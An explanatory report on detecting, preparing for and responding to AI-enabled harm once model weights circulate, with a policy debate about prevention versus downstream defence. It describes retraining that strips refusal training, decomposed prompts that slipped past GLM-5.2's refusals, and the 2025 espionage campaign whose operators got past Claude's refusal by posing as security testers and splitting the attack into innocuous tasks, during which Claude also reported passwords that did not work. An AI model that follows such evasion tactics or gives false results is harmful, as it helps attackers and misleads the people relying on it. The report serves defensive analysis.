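# Detecting, preparing for and responding to AI-enabled harm after prevention fails

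## Copied models and the defences that remain

AI-enabled harm is damage that someone does with the help of an AI model. A criminal may use a model to write fraudulent emails or look for a way into a company's network, and someone with worse aims may ask it about pathogens. Developers mostly rely on prevention, which means stopping a harmful use before it begins. They train models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model returns, and close the accounts of people who break the rules.

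All of this depends on users reaching the model through the developer. A person with their own copy can bypass the developer, so other people have to deal with the harm by other means. Detection means noticing a harmful use, or its first effects, early enough to act. Preparedness covers the plans, stocks, legal powers, training and repairs put in place before an incident. Response is action during the incident to stop it or limit the damage, and recovery is restoring services and repairing losses afterwards.

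### Weights, and how copies get out

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. To answer a prompt, a computer converts the prompt into numbers and combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model unobserved and change it by training it further.

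The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through a service. A hosted provider is a company that runs a model on its own or rented machines and serves it over the internet. Developers lose control of copies of a model that are released, leaked or stolen.

Models usually become available to copy because their developers release them as open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Amazon published those of Ergo on 1 December, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The standard example of a leak is Meta's Llama. Meta offered the model to researchers on request in 2023, and a week later the weights were available online, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*.

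As of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights. Thefts could still have happened, since a capable thief has every reason to keep quiet and a developer may not know that its weights were taken. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

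How the weights get out matters because a developer who releases them on purpose can test and strengthen its controls first. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to do this, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A leak or theft gives the developer no such time to prepare. A thief may also get a stronger model than any that developers have published.

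### What a copy escapes

A developer cannot ban or monitor someone who runs a copy of the weights on their own machine, because that person has no account and the developer cannot see their prompts. If the person rents a hosted service to run the copy, the provider of that service may still see some of their activity. People with a copy can also avoid the developer's filters. A filter is usually a separate program, often a small model called a classifier, that checks requests and answers as they pass through the developer's servers. A developer can publish the filter alongside the weights, but the person with the copy decides whether to switch it on.

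Refusal training is different because it changes the weights themselves. A fresh copy of the model therefore still refuses, but further modification can undo the training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached the same view in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

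Some recent models had weak safeguards to begin with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but refused none of ten tasks that had it work step by step towards an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. CAISI used only prompts and did not change the model's weights, so its results understate how easily a determined person could misuse the model. The safeguards of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, also did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks, according to the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Refusal training still has some value in a copy because many users lack the skill or the motive to remove it, but it is weakest against people who have both.

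When the developer of a closed model discovers a weakness, it can fix the model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, and people who hold copies of the old one can keep using it. Some users consider this an advantage because nobody else can change or retire a model they depend on.

Recall fails for a similar reason. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users who would not know where else to look. But people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies, and any of them can upload it elsewhere.

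Removing dangerous material from the training data survives copying better than other controls, because the model never learns the material and a later user has to teach it from scratch. This filtering can be ten times as effective against deliberate retraining as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful knowledge. A developer can also retrain its own model for harm before release to see how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025 and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

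### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are weaker than the best closed ones. Researchers usually express the difference as a lag, which is the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score on a set of tests and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. In mid-2026, common estimates of the lag ran from 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability tested.

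Newer and more specific figures exist. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a running list of estimates in *Open-weight models*. The latest figure there for cyber ability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla, which argues for open models, gives an estimate in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) based on the length of task a model can complete.

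| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
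| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months (best US model: about 6) |

The lag is probably between three and eight months, and the column is not good evidence of a trend. CAISI and Epoch AI measured general ability within weeks of each other, and their results differ by a factor of two. Part of the reason may be the choice of tests. CAISI uses one software test that it wrote and keeps private so that developers can't train on the answers. GLM-5.2 did markedly worse on that test than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed the model above Opus 4.7 on coding. AISI, which used its own tests throughout, did find that the lag had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

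The figure also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it and 93 days behind a month later, though the model had not changed. All these dates are also based on public releases, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

A lag in months is a poor guide to how well a model does on the hardest tasks. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 tried to build exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts.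 The network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the one success is weaker evidence that Kimi K3 could attack a defended network.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare for copied models. It is usually called the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability first appearing in a few controlled models and its becoming widely available. Theft of a controlled model would eliminate that buffer. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. At a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would catch up with them between August and November that year, though AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat jumps of that size. Once open-weight models catch up, price will not hold attackers back for long. At list prices, one run of the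 simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### One attack along the causal chain

People can still intervene at several points after losing control of a model. Bernardi and colleagues arrange these points along a causal chain of five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, in which an attacker sends fraudulent emails tailored to each recipient.

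Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that writes fluent, personal emails (development) and publishes the weights (diffusion). A criminal downloads the model and has it write to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). One employee falls for the message, and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's confidential files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a state, which uses them to copy a weapon or find its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

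Measures at the first two steps change what models can do or who can access them, and copying defeats most of these measures. Bernardi and colleagues call all later measures adaptation, which aims to reduce harm once the capability has spread. They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, each acting before one of the remaining steps.

Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The manufacturer can make its staff's names and contact details difficult to find. The state can prosecute phishers, which counts as avoidance even though punishment comes after the crime, because the prospect of punishment deters people. Defence is for phishing emails that arrive anyway. The manufacturer trains its staff to recognise them, installs software that flags suspicious messages, and lets very few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

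Remedy assumes that the criminal has already broken in. The company may have planted false documents on its servers, so that the buyer of the stolen plans cannot trust them. The government can discourage the company's engineers from working for the buyer, since plans are often of limited use without people who know how to carry them out. For common financial scams, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the same researchers, mentions insurance and compensation for victims.

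The framework helps people list options. Bernardi and colleagues take no position on the merits of the measures in their examples, and people disagree about how far society should rely on adaptation instead of controls on models. Users of the framework also have some choice about where each step falls. For example, a company worried about all kinds of break-ins would build its analysis around the break-in and treat phishing as one of several possible causes, along with a dishonest employee.

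The evidence that adaptation can work on a large scale comes from older technologies. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept rising. The essay credits speed limits, awareness campaigns and changed attitudes to drink-driving, along with seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones. The last three are changes to the car, so the example does not show how much society's own adjustments achieved. The process also took decades, whereas the buffer for AI is several months.

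### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

Resilience is the ability of a society or system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. These four functions describe what a measure achieves, whereas detection, preparedness, response and recovery describe what people do and when. The two lists therefore overlap but do not match item for item.

Resisting depends mostly on preparedness. If the arms manufacturer requires a second proof of identity at login, a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. Resistance can also come from downstream infrastructure, the services outside AI that a harmful plan must use. A firm that makes DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences and check who placed it. A suspicious order is then also a signal, an observation that makes someone more likely to notice a harmful use.

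Detection and response help absorb a shock, which means keeping essential functions going while it lasts. Once somebody notices the intruder, the company can cut off the infected part of its network and move critical work to backup systems. In an outbreak, health authorities can identify the agent, trace contacts and impose quarantines. How much these measures can achieve depends on lead time, the time between detection and the moment when action would come too late to help. For the arms manufacturer, lead time runs from the first alarm to the moment the files leave the building. If the first alarm is the appearance of the copied weapon, the manufacturer had no lead time.

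The third function corresponds to recovery. The company rebuilds its systems from backups kept disconnected from the network, without paying a ransom, and a health service draws on its stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics. Someone had to make the backups and fill the stockpile beforehand, so recovery depends on preparedness even though the two have separate names.

Adapting has no single counterpart in the other list. The company reports the attack to an authority, other firms learn from the report, and regulators change a rule, which all helps prepare for the next attack. There is little evidence so far on how well most such measures work against AI-assisted harm, and counting them can give false assurance because of what engineers call common-cause failure. If the alarms, the backup systems and the response team's phones all run on one network, a single intrusion can disable all of them.

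## Three views on how far to rely on later defences

Nearly everyone wants some prevention and some later defence, but they disagree about which to rely on more, and so about what governments should pay for and forbid. One group puts prevention first, because nobody can take back a released model. Another relies mainly on downstream defence, meaning measures that work even after someone has a capable model, such as checks on DNA orders or repairs to vulnerable software. The third group wants to use prevention to delay the spread of a dangerous ability while society builds the other defences.

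People in all three groups accept that controls inside a model don't last long once outsiders have its weights. The computer scientist Stephen Casper (2025) reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that he found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had retrained specifically to remove their safeguards. The best protections at the time could withstand perhaps two hundred steps (small adjustments to the weights) of deliberate retraining.

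People draw opposite conclusions from this. If the controls don't survive release, a developer can withhold the model, or society can stop relying on the controls.

### Prevention first

The case for prevention starts from the fact that a developer can release a withheld model later but can never withdraw one it has released. Even someone who thinks a model is probably safe therefore has a reason to wait, as long as waiting has few downsides and the mistake would be permanent.

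Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, applies similar reasoning to governments, asking which events would leave them unable to restrain AI development if they later wanted to. These include the release of catastrophically dangerous models, the spread of AI hardware, and continued progress in algorithms, which lets people build an equally capable model with less computing power. Researchers understand AI development too poorly to know when governments will reach a point of no return, so Barnett recommends acting early, with policies that cost relatively little today.

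Advocates of prevention also doubt that a response can always come in time. An attacker may copy a company's files in minutes. A virus that spreads before its carriers feel ill may reach several countries before a doctor recognises it. A late response can still reduce the number of cases, but it can't help the people who have already died.

A defence that usually works may also not be good enough when one failure kills thousands. If later defences stop 95% of attempted attacks and 20 groups each make one independent attempt, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. If prevention halves the number of attempts, that chance falls to about 40%. These figures are invented, and they are not in themselves an argument for prevention. Raising the success rate of later defences from 95% to 97.5% would have almost the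 same effect, so the choice depends on which improvement is easier to achieve.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper and several co-authors, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, published it in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. The paper ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

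In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviewed Casper about the work. An event counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds to define a critical incident or risk. Casper expects the attackers will probably have used either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

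This prediction is broad. It mainly rules out an attack through a closed model with good safeguards, and after any attack through a closed model, most people would decide that its safeguards had been poor. It also concerns only where the attackers would get their help, so tighter control of the chemicals might still have stopped the attack more cheaply than better model safeguards. But if Casper is right, a fairly small number of companies can make the attack less likely through choices they are making now.

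Developers' safeguards have plenty of room to improve. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes plans for mass-casualty bombings in US cities and strikes on the electrical grid. Getting a plan is still far from carrying out an attack, since the investigators did not have to obtain explosives or avoid the police. People who favour prevention can treat the finding as a list of weaknesses that developers still need to fix, while those who favour downstream defence can treat it as evidence that even the richest developers can't prevent misuse.

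### The argument about poor countries

Rich countries can at least try to build later defences, but many poorer countries can't do so quickly, and a model released in one country soon becomes available in all the others. Bernardi and colleagues, who want societies to adapt more, accept that adaptation depends on institutions that can organise collective action and on organisations with the money and skill to monitor and respond to AI risks.

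A country cannot download those institutions. Coping with an outbreak takes clinics, sanitation, vaccination plans and supply chains that keep working during a quarantine. A country with fewer electrical engineers may take longer to restore power after an attack on its grid. A new government without contacts at the large technology companies may struggle to get help against a disinformation campaign in dozens of local languages.

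The damage can also be progress that never happens. Suppose a region tries to set up its own digital banking system, but rivals with AI tools break into it repeatedly until the organisers give up. People there keep using cash, or they later buy a protected system from a foreign company and then depend on that company.

Violent groups in poorer countries already use AI. In summer 2025 and early 2026, Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group that began in north-eastern Nigeria. They said the group had started using AI years earlier, and it now uses AI in both combat and daily operations. Such interviews can't establish how many more people the group has killed as a result, but they do weaken the idea that such groups lack the interest or skill to use AI.

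Strong defences in rich countries therefore don't make a release safe. A developer that asked only whether the United States could cope with a new model would pass much of the risk to people who had no say in the decision.

Some defences spread easily between countries. When a software company repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, and most of the world's airports copied the security procedures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Poor countries also differ widely, and India could build many things that the Democratic Republic of Congo could not. A harder problem for the argument is that weak defences are a strong reason for prevention only if prevention can last. Open-weight models trail closed ones so closely that withholding a model may give a country only a few extra months, when it needs years to train engineers and build clinics.

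### How long prevention can last

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks nonproliferation can't contain a dangerous AI capability for long. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most capable models at any given time, which need more and more computing power to train. A fixed-capability target concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox at home. The first model with that ability may be extremely expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

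Misuse by terrorists depends on a fixed level of capability. A group that wants to attack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive, and they would also work less well.

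Advocates of prevention can reply that even a temporary delay is worthwhile, and that the alternative to an intrusive policy may be a catastrophe. Some of them also want less than their language suggests. Casper has called powerful open-weight models inevitable, which leaves room to argue about when they arrive and how carefully developers prepare them. Toner finds that when pressed, many people who speak of nonproliferation want to hold back open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing the best American models and give defenders a head start. Many of these people are at least as worried about AI systems escaping human control as about terrorists. A defence against terrorists would not necessarily help prevent loss of control, and Toner applies the argument about fixed capabilities only to misuse.

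### Downstream defence first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe the view of AI behind this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think that, like electricity and the internet, it may transform the economy but will do so over decades, and that people can remain in control of it. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

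They argue, among other things, that a model often can't determine what a request is for. A persuasive email to a company's staff may look the same whether the sender wants to sell software or steal passwords. If the model refuses to write such emails, it fails many honest users, and if it agrees, it helps some criminals. The email service that receives the message has more information, because it can check who sent it, how many other people got a copy and where the links lead. The argument is weaker for requests with few innocent uses. Very few people need instructions for making a virus spread more easily, so refusing to provide them affects few honest users.

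In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on the release of AI would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, international inspections and even military confrontation. Governments could enforce those limits to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. The main techniques are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months.

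A government that wanted to stop an ability from spreading would therefore have to impose stricter controls each time the existing ones weakened. It might begin with tests before release, then license models, ban some open weights and restrict ordinary paid access to the strongest closed models. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of such controls to say where they would stop. They also point out that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat all the controls. The damage would then be greater if society had relied on them and built few other defences.

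Downstream defences don't depend on knowing whether an attacker used AI, or which model. A hospital that repairs its software is better protected against hackers whether or not they use AI. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to buy materials, get access to special equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can make each of those steps harder now. They can also ask trusted experts to try, with the help of AI, to get dangerous compounds made, which would show where existing checks fail.

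The historical evidence comes mostly from computing. When the first worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, caused billions of dollars in damage, software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, repaired flaws faster and paid outsiders to report new ones. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Later, programmers built tools called fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. For years, fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because a company has better access to its own systems than an intruder.

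Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years were bad, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. The comparison with fuzzers also has limits. A fuzzer finds a flaw, but a person has to carry out the rest of the attack, whereas some recent models can carry out many successive steps of an attack on a simulated network. The skill needed to exploit a flaw is therefore a weaker barrier than it was.

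Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of how technology spreads creates a more serious difficulty. Factories took nearly 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. They expect organisations to be similarly slow with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also note that an attacker doesn't have to go through this process. Most defenders do, because they are hospitals, schools, power companies and government agencies. By this reasoning, a hospital may take years to protect itself against a model that criminals can start using on the day it appears.

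One reply is that some defences require almost no change from the people they protect, such as browsers that update themselves overnight. Another is that controls on release don't solve the problem either, since they gain only a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also requires the government to pass laws, find money, coordinate many agencies, build early warning systems and get information to local organisations quickly, and they describe the American record as underwhelming. They think repairing that process is better than relying on emergency powers over AI companies. Their strategy therefore depends on a reform that, by their own account, has barely begun.

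Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the essay in answer to the journalist Derek Thompson, who objects that AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their developers didn't expect. Thompson thinks this may force governments to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that resilience helps wherever and whenever a risk arises. That is true of general measures such as backups, spare hospital capacity and disease monitoring, but less true of specific ones, because a company can check its orders only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

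Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan gave a broader version of the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They want many kinds of defence, including work on making models behave as people intend, but they say resilience is the most neglected part and must become central. They also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. Kapoor and Narayanan had already accepted that good testing before release could give defenders longer to prepare.

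### Prevention to buy time

Toner's strategy is to use that time, the adaptation buffer, for large projects with a deadline. While it lasts, society knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could help power and water operators rework their security, and software companies could build the newest AI abilities into defensive products before attackers get them. Health agencies could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and pay for drugs that each work against many viruses. Toner, who is not a specialist in either field, offers these as examples of the necessary scale and leaves the exact list to experts.

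Society can lengthen the buffer at either end. Developers can keep a capable model private for longer, which delays when everyone has the capability. Researchers can predict a capability before it arrives, so that work starts sooner. For example, some AI companies run uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model. When OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

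As a simple estimate, systems are exposed for the time the repair takes, plus any delay before it starts, minus the length of the buffer. If the buffer lasts 6 months and operators start immediately but need 18 months to repair their systems, attackers have the capability for 12 months before the last repair is done. These figures are invented, and the table changes one or two of them at a time.

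| What happens | Buffer | Repair starts | Repair takes | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 months | At once | 18 months | 12 |
| Developers withhold the model for 3 more months | 9 months | At once | 18 months | 9 |
| Researchers predict the capability 6 months ahead | 6 months | 6 months early | 18 months | 6 |
| Both of these | 9 months | 6 months early | 18 months | 3 |
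| Funding arrives late | 6 months | 6 months late | 18 months | 18 |
| Someone steals and publishes the model on the first day | None | At once | 18 months | 18 |

A month of warning from a good forecast helps defenders as much as a month of keeping the model private, and it doesn't require anyone to restrict access. Defenders who start slowly lose time to prepare, just as they would if the model were stolen.

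Judging the buffer only by when the last repair is finished understates its benefit, because most repairs happen in stages. Suppose the 18 months cover a hundred hospitals, which engineers repair at a steady rate. If attackers get the capability after six months, about 33 hospitals are already safe. The other 67 are repaired over the next year, which leaves a total of about 400 hospital-months of exposure, compared with 900 without any buffer. A buffer that covers only a third of the repair time therefore removes more than half of the exposure. The benefit is smaller if attackers look for unrepaired hospitals, and larger if engineers start with the hospitals that matter most.

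Anthropic has tried a version of this approach. Under Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, it gave selected organisations access to its closed model Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. In an October 2026 blueprint, OpenAI called the same opportunity a temporary "defender's window". The idea is that defenders who use a better model than their attackers can stay ahead even as both improve. Toner expects this to work to some extent in some cases. A stronger model can find a flaw in minutes, but someone still has to write a safe repair, test it and persuade thousands of organisations to install it.

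Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have the fewest people to act on a warning. Defenders' head start may also be over already, if open-weight models have caught up with Mythos Preview as quickly as AISI's estimate of the lag implies.

Critics of the strategy can point out that a buffer has no value unless somebody uses it. Months of restricted access may pass with very little repair work, and the people who wanted the restriction may then ask for more time. Toner accepts that the plan could fail in other ways too. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Power and water companies may be extremely hard to reform. And if several threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic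 upheaval and conflict between states, Toner does not think society's chances are good.

Toner replies that a government that tried to restrict access indefinitely would face the same fast progress and have fewer defences in place when the restriction failed. This is a strong argument against indefinite controls, but a weaker one against Barnett, who worries that a release may remove options that governments would later want, whatever they have repaired in the meantime.

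### Where the views part

The three views differ less on policy than their labels suggest, since Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan would all accept some delay, and Casper doesn't expect open models to disappear. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different expectations about the facts, which may vary by type of harm.

How far to rely on later defences depends partly on how much of an attacker's activity other people can still see. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* treats detection at the model as lost once a terrorist can run a powerful model on local hardware. That is right about the prompts, but a person who plans to make a weapon may still have to order materials, and an intruder has to send traffic through someone else's network. The case for later defences is stronger when an attack needs more of these steps and when somebody checks them carefully. If an offender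 can do everything on one computer, outsiders have nothing to notice until the harm has begun.

Another disagreement is about lead time. A bank may be able to stop a suspicious payment before the money leaves, but a company may not discover an intruder until the files have been stolen. Timing also matters over months and years, because a country that can repair its hospitals in the time available has much less reason to demand more.

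People also disagree about how much of the damage anyone can undo. A society might reasonably accept more fraud and cyberattacks in return for wide access to useful models, because banks can refund customers and companies can restore their systems from backups. But nobody can bring back people killed by an epidemic. Barnett's caution is most persuasive where both the release and the harm are permanent, and it is harder to justify where the release is permanent but the harm can be repaired.

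The last disagreement is about common-cause failure. Kapoor and Narayanan criticise controls on AI models for depending on a single chokepoint, and prefer resilience because it spreads defences across society. This contrast holds only if those defences are independent, but hospitals, water companies and local councils often buy the same software, use the same cloud providers and call the same few specialists after an attack.

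## What model hosts and cloud providers can still detect

AI companies and cloud companies can't see what someone does with copied weights on their own computer. But the largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so many users rent a hosted service, or rent processors and install the model themselves. Either way, a company has records it could check for misuse.

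These records become less useful over time. If the amount of hardware needed for a given ability falls as quickly as Toner expects, people who want that ability will soon no longer need to rent machines.

### Who can see what

Four kinds of company may hold such records, and some companies have more than one role. Hugging Face, for example, both distributes model files and runs models for customers.

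| Company | What it can see | What removes the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Prompts, answers, account and payment details, times of use | Stolen or false accounts; work split between accounts or providers |
| Third-party host serving copied weights | The same, if it keeps records and checks them | A move to another host |
| Site that distributes model files | Download counts, uploaders' accounts, modified versions that people publish | Private copying; uploads to another site |
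| Cloud firm renting out processors | Customer and payment details, number of processors, hours of use, volume of traffic | Resellers; false accounts; jobs too small to stand out |

The developer can see the most. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps, the developer can see each command the model issues and each result it gets back. The developer can then search other accounts for the same pattern.

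A third-party host can see just as much, but it may have no staff who investigate misuse, and some hosts barely know their customers. According to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, several hosts offer free access and require at most a verified phone number. A ban is also less of a setback, because the offender can use the same open-weight model at another host the same day, whereas someone banned by Anthropic has to find another way to reach Claude.

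Sites that distribute models can count downloads but can't track what people do with a model afterward. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report more than three million monthly downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face. The number of users could be lower or higher, because automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly and one person can pass a single download to many others. Uploads are more informative, because people who publish a model without its safeguards usually want others to find it and so tend to describe it openly. Researchers have also found versions that someone retrained specifically for malicious tasks.

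Cloud firms don't normally inspect the software that customers run on rented machines. A firm may recognise when a customer is training a large model, because training occupies many processors for weeks. Running a finished model looks much the same whether it is writing phishing emails or answering questions about refunds. The firm's records become more useful after someone reports a crime, because a victim may know which internet address an attack came from and the firm may know who was renting it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which a criminal ran part of the operation on ten servers rented from Amazon.

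### The 2025 espionage case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

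Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got round this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, so a filter that judged one request at a time had little evidence of misuse.

Anthropic says it detected the group because the activity was sustained, but doesn't explain exactly what triggered the detection. The records also contained clues to how the group was working. At its busiest, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, which no person could have typed. Claude was also taking in far more data than it wrote, as one would expect if it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining something to a reader. An investigator can find such patterns only by looking at an account's activity over time.

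Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the campaign extended. It banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

Ten days is a long time compared with the speed of the attack. In one example, Claude needed one to four hours to find a weakness and get in, and a person spent at most ten minutes reviewing its work. Copying and sorting a database took another two to six hours. Anthropic gives no date for the start of the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long the group worked before anyone noticed. The organisations the group had already entered probably had little or no lead time left.

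A ban also couldn't undo those break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, who could continue without Claude. The warnings may have done more good than the bans, because the victims could lock the intruders out. Detection probably helped some organisations that the group had not yet entered, though it's hard to know how many. Some attempts would have failed anyway, partly because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

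If the group had run a copied model on its own machines, the victims would have had to rely on signs of intrusion in their own networks. A copied model would also have been weaker, which may be why a well-funded group used a closed model despite the risk of discovery. That reason weakens as the lag between copied and closed models shrinks.

### What the newer threat reports add

AI companies now regularly publish reports of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found them through automated checks and human investigation. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison.

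Neither number is a detection rate. A company can't calculate the share of offenders it catches, because it doesn't know how many it misses. If bans double next year, the cause could be better detection, more misuse or stricter rules.

The individual cases are more informative, although Anthropic chooses them because they are notable and warns that they aren't typical. Its September 2026 report covers misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals stole an API key, a code that lets a customer's software use Claude, and used it for about three weeks, during which they attacked several other organisations. The key belonged to a legitimate customer, so the account details identified a victim of the theft, and only the activity could reveal that someone else was using the key.

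Investigators can also no longer assume that a large, complex campaign needs a skilled team, often one backed by a government. Anthropic has now seen lone individuals run such campaigns with AI. A provider may therefore recognise an attack from its pattern and still have little idea who is responsible.

Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which somebody trained another model on Claude's answers. It says strong safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber work. That is a plausible explanation, but the finding would be the same if a skilled group had misused the models undetected.

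One suspicious activity sometimes leads investigators to a much larger operation. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia that were promoting a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company started with AI-generated social media posts and traced them to a website with copied academic work and a country ranking that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people, but the investigation exposed much that the operators had done without AI.

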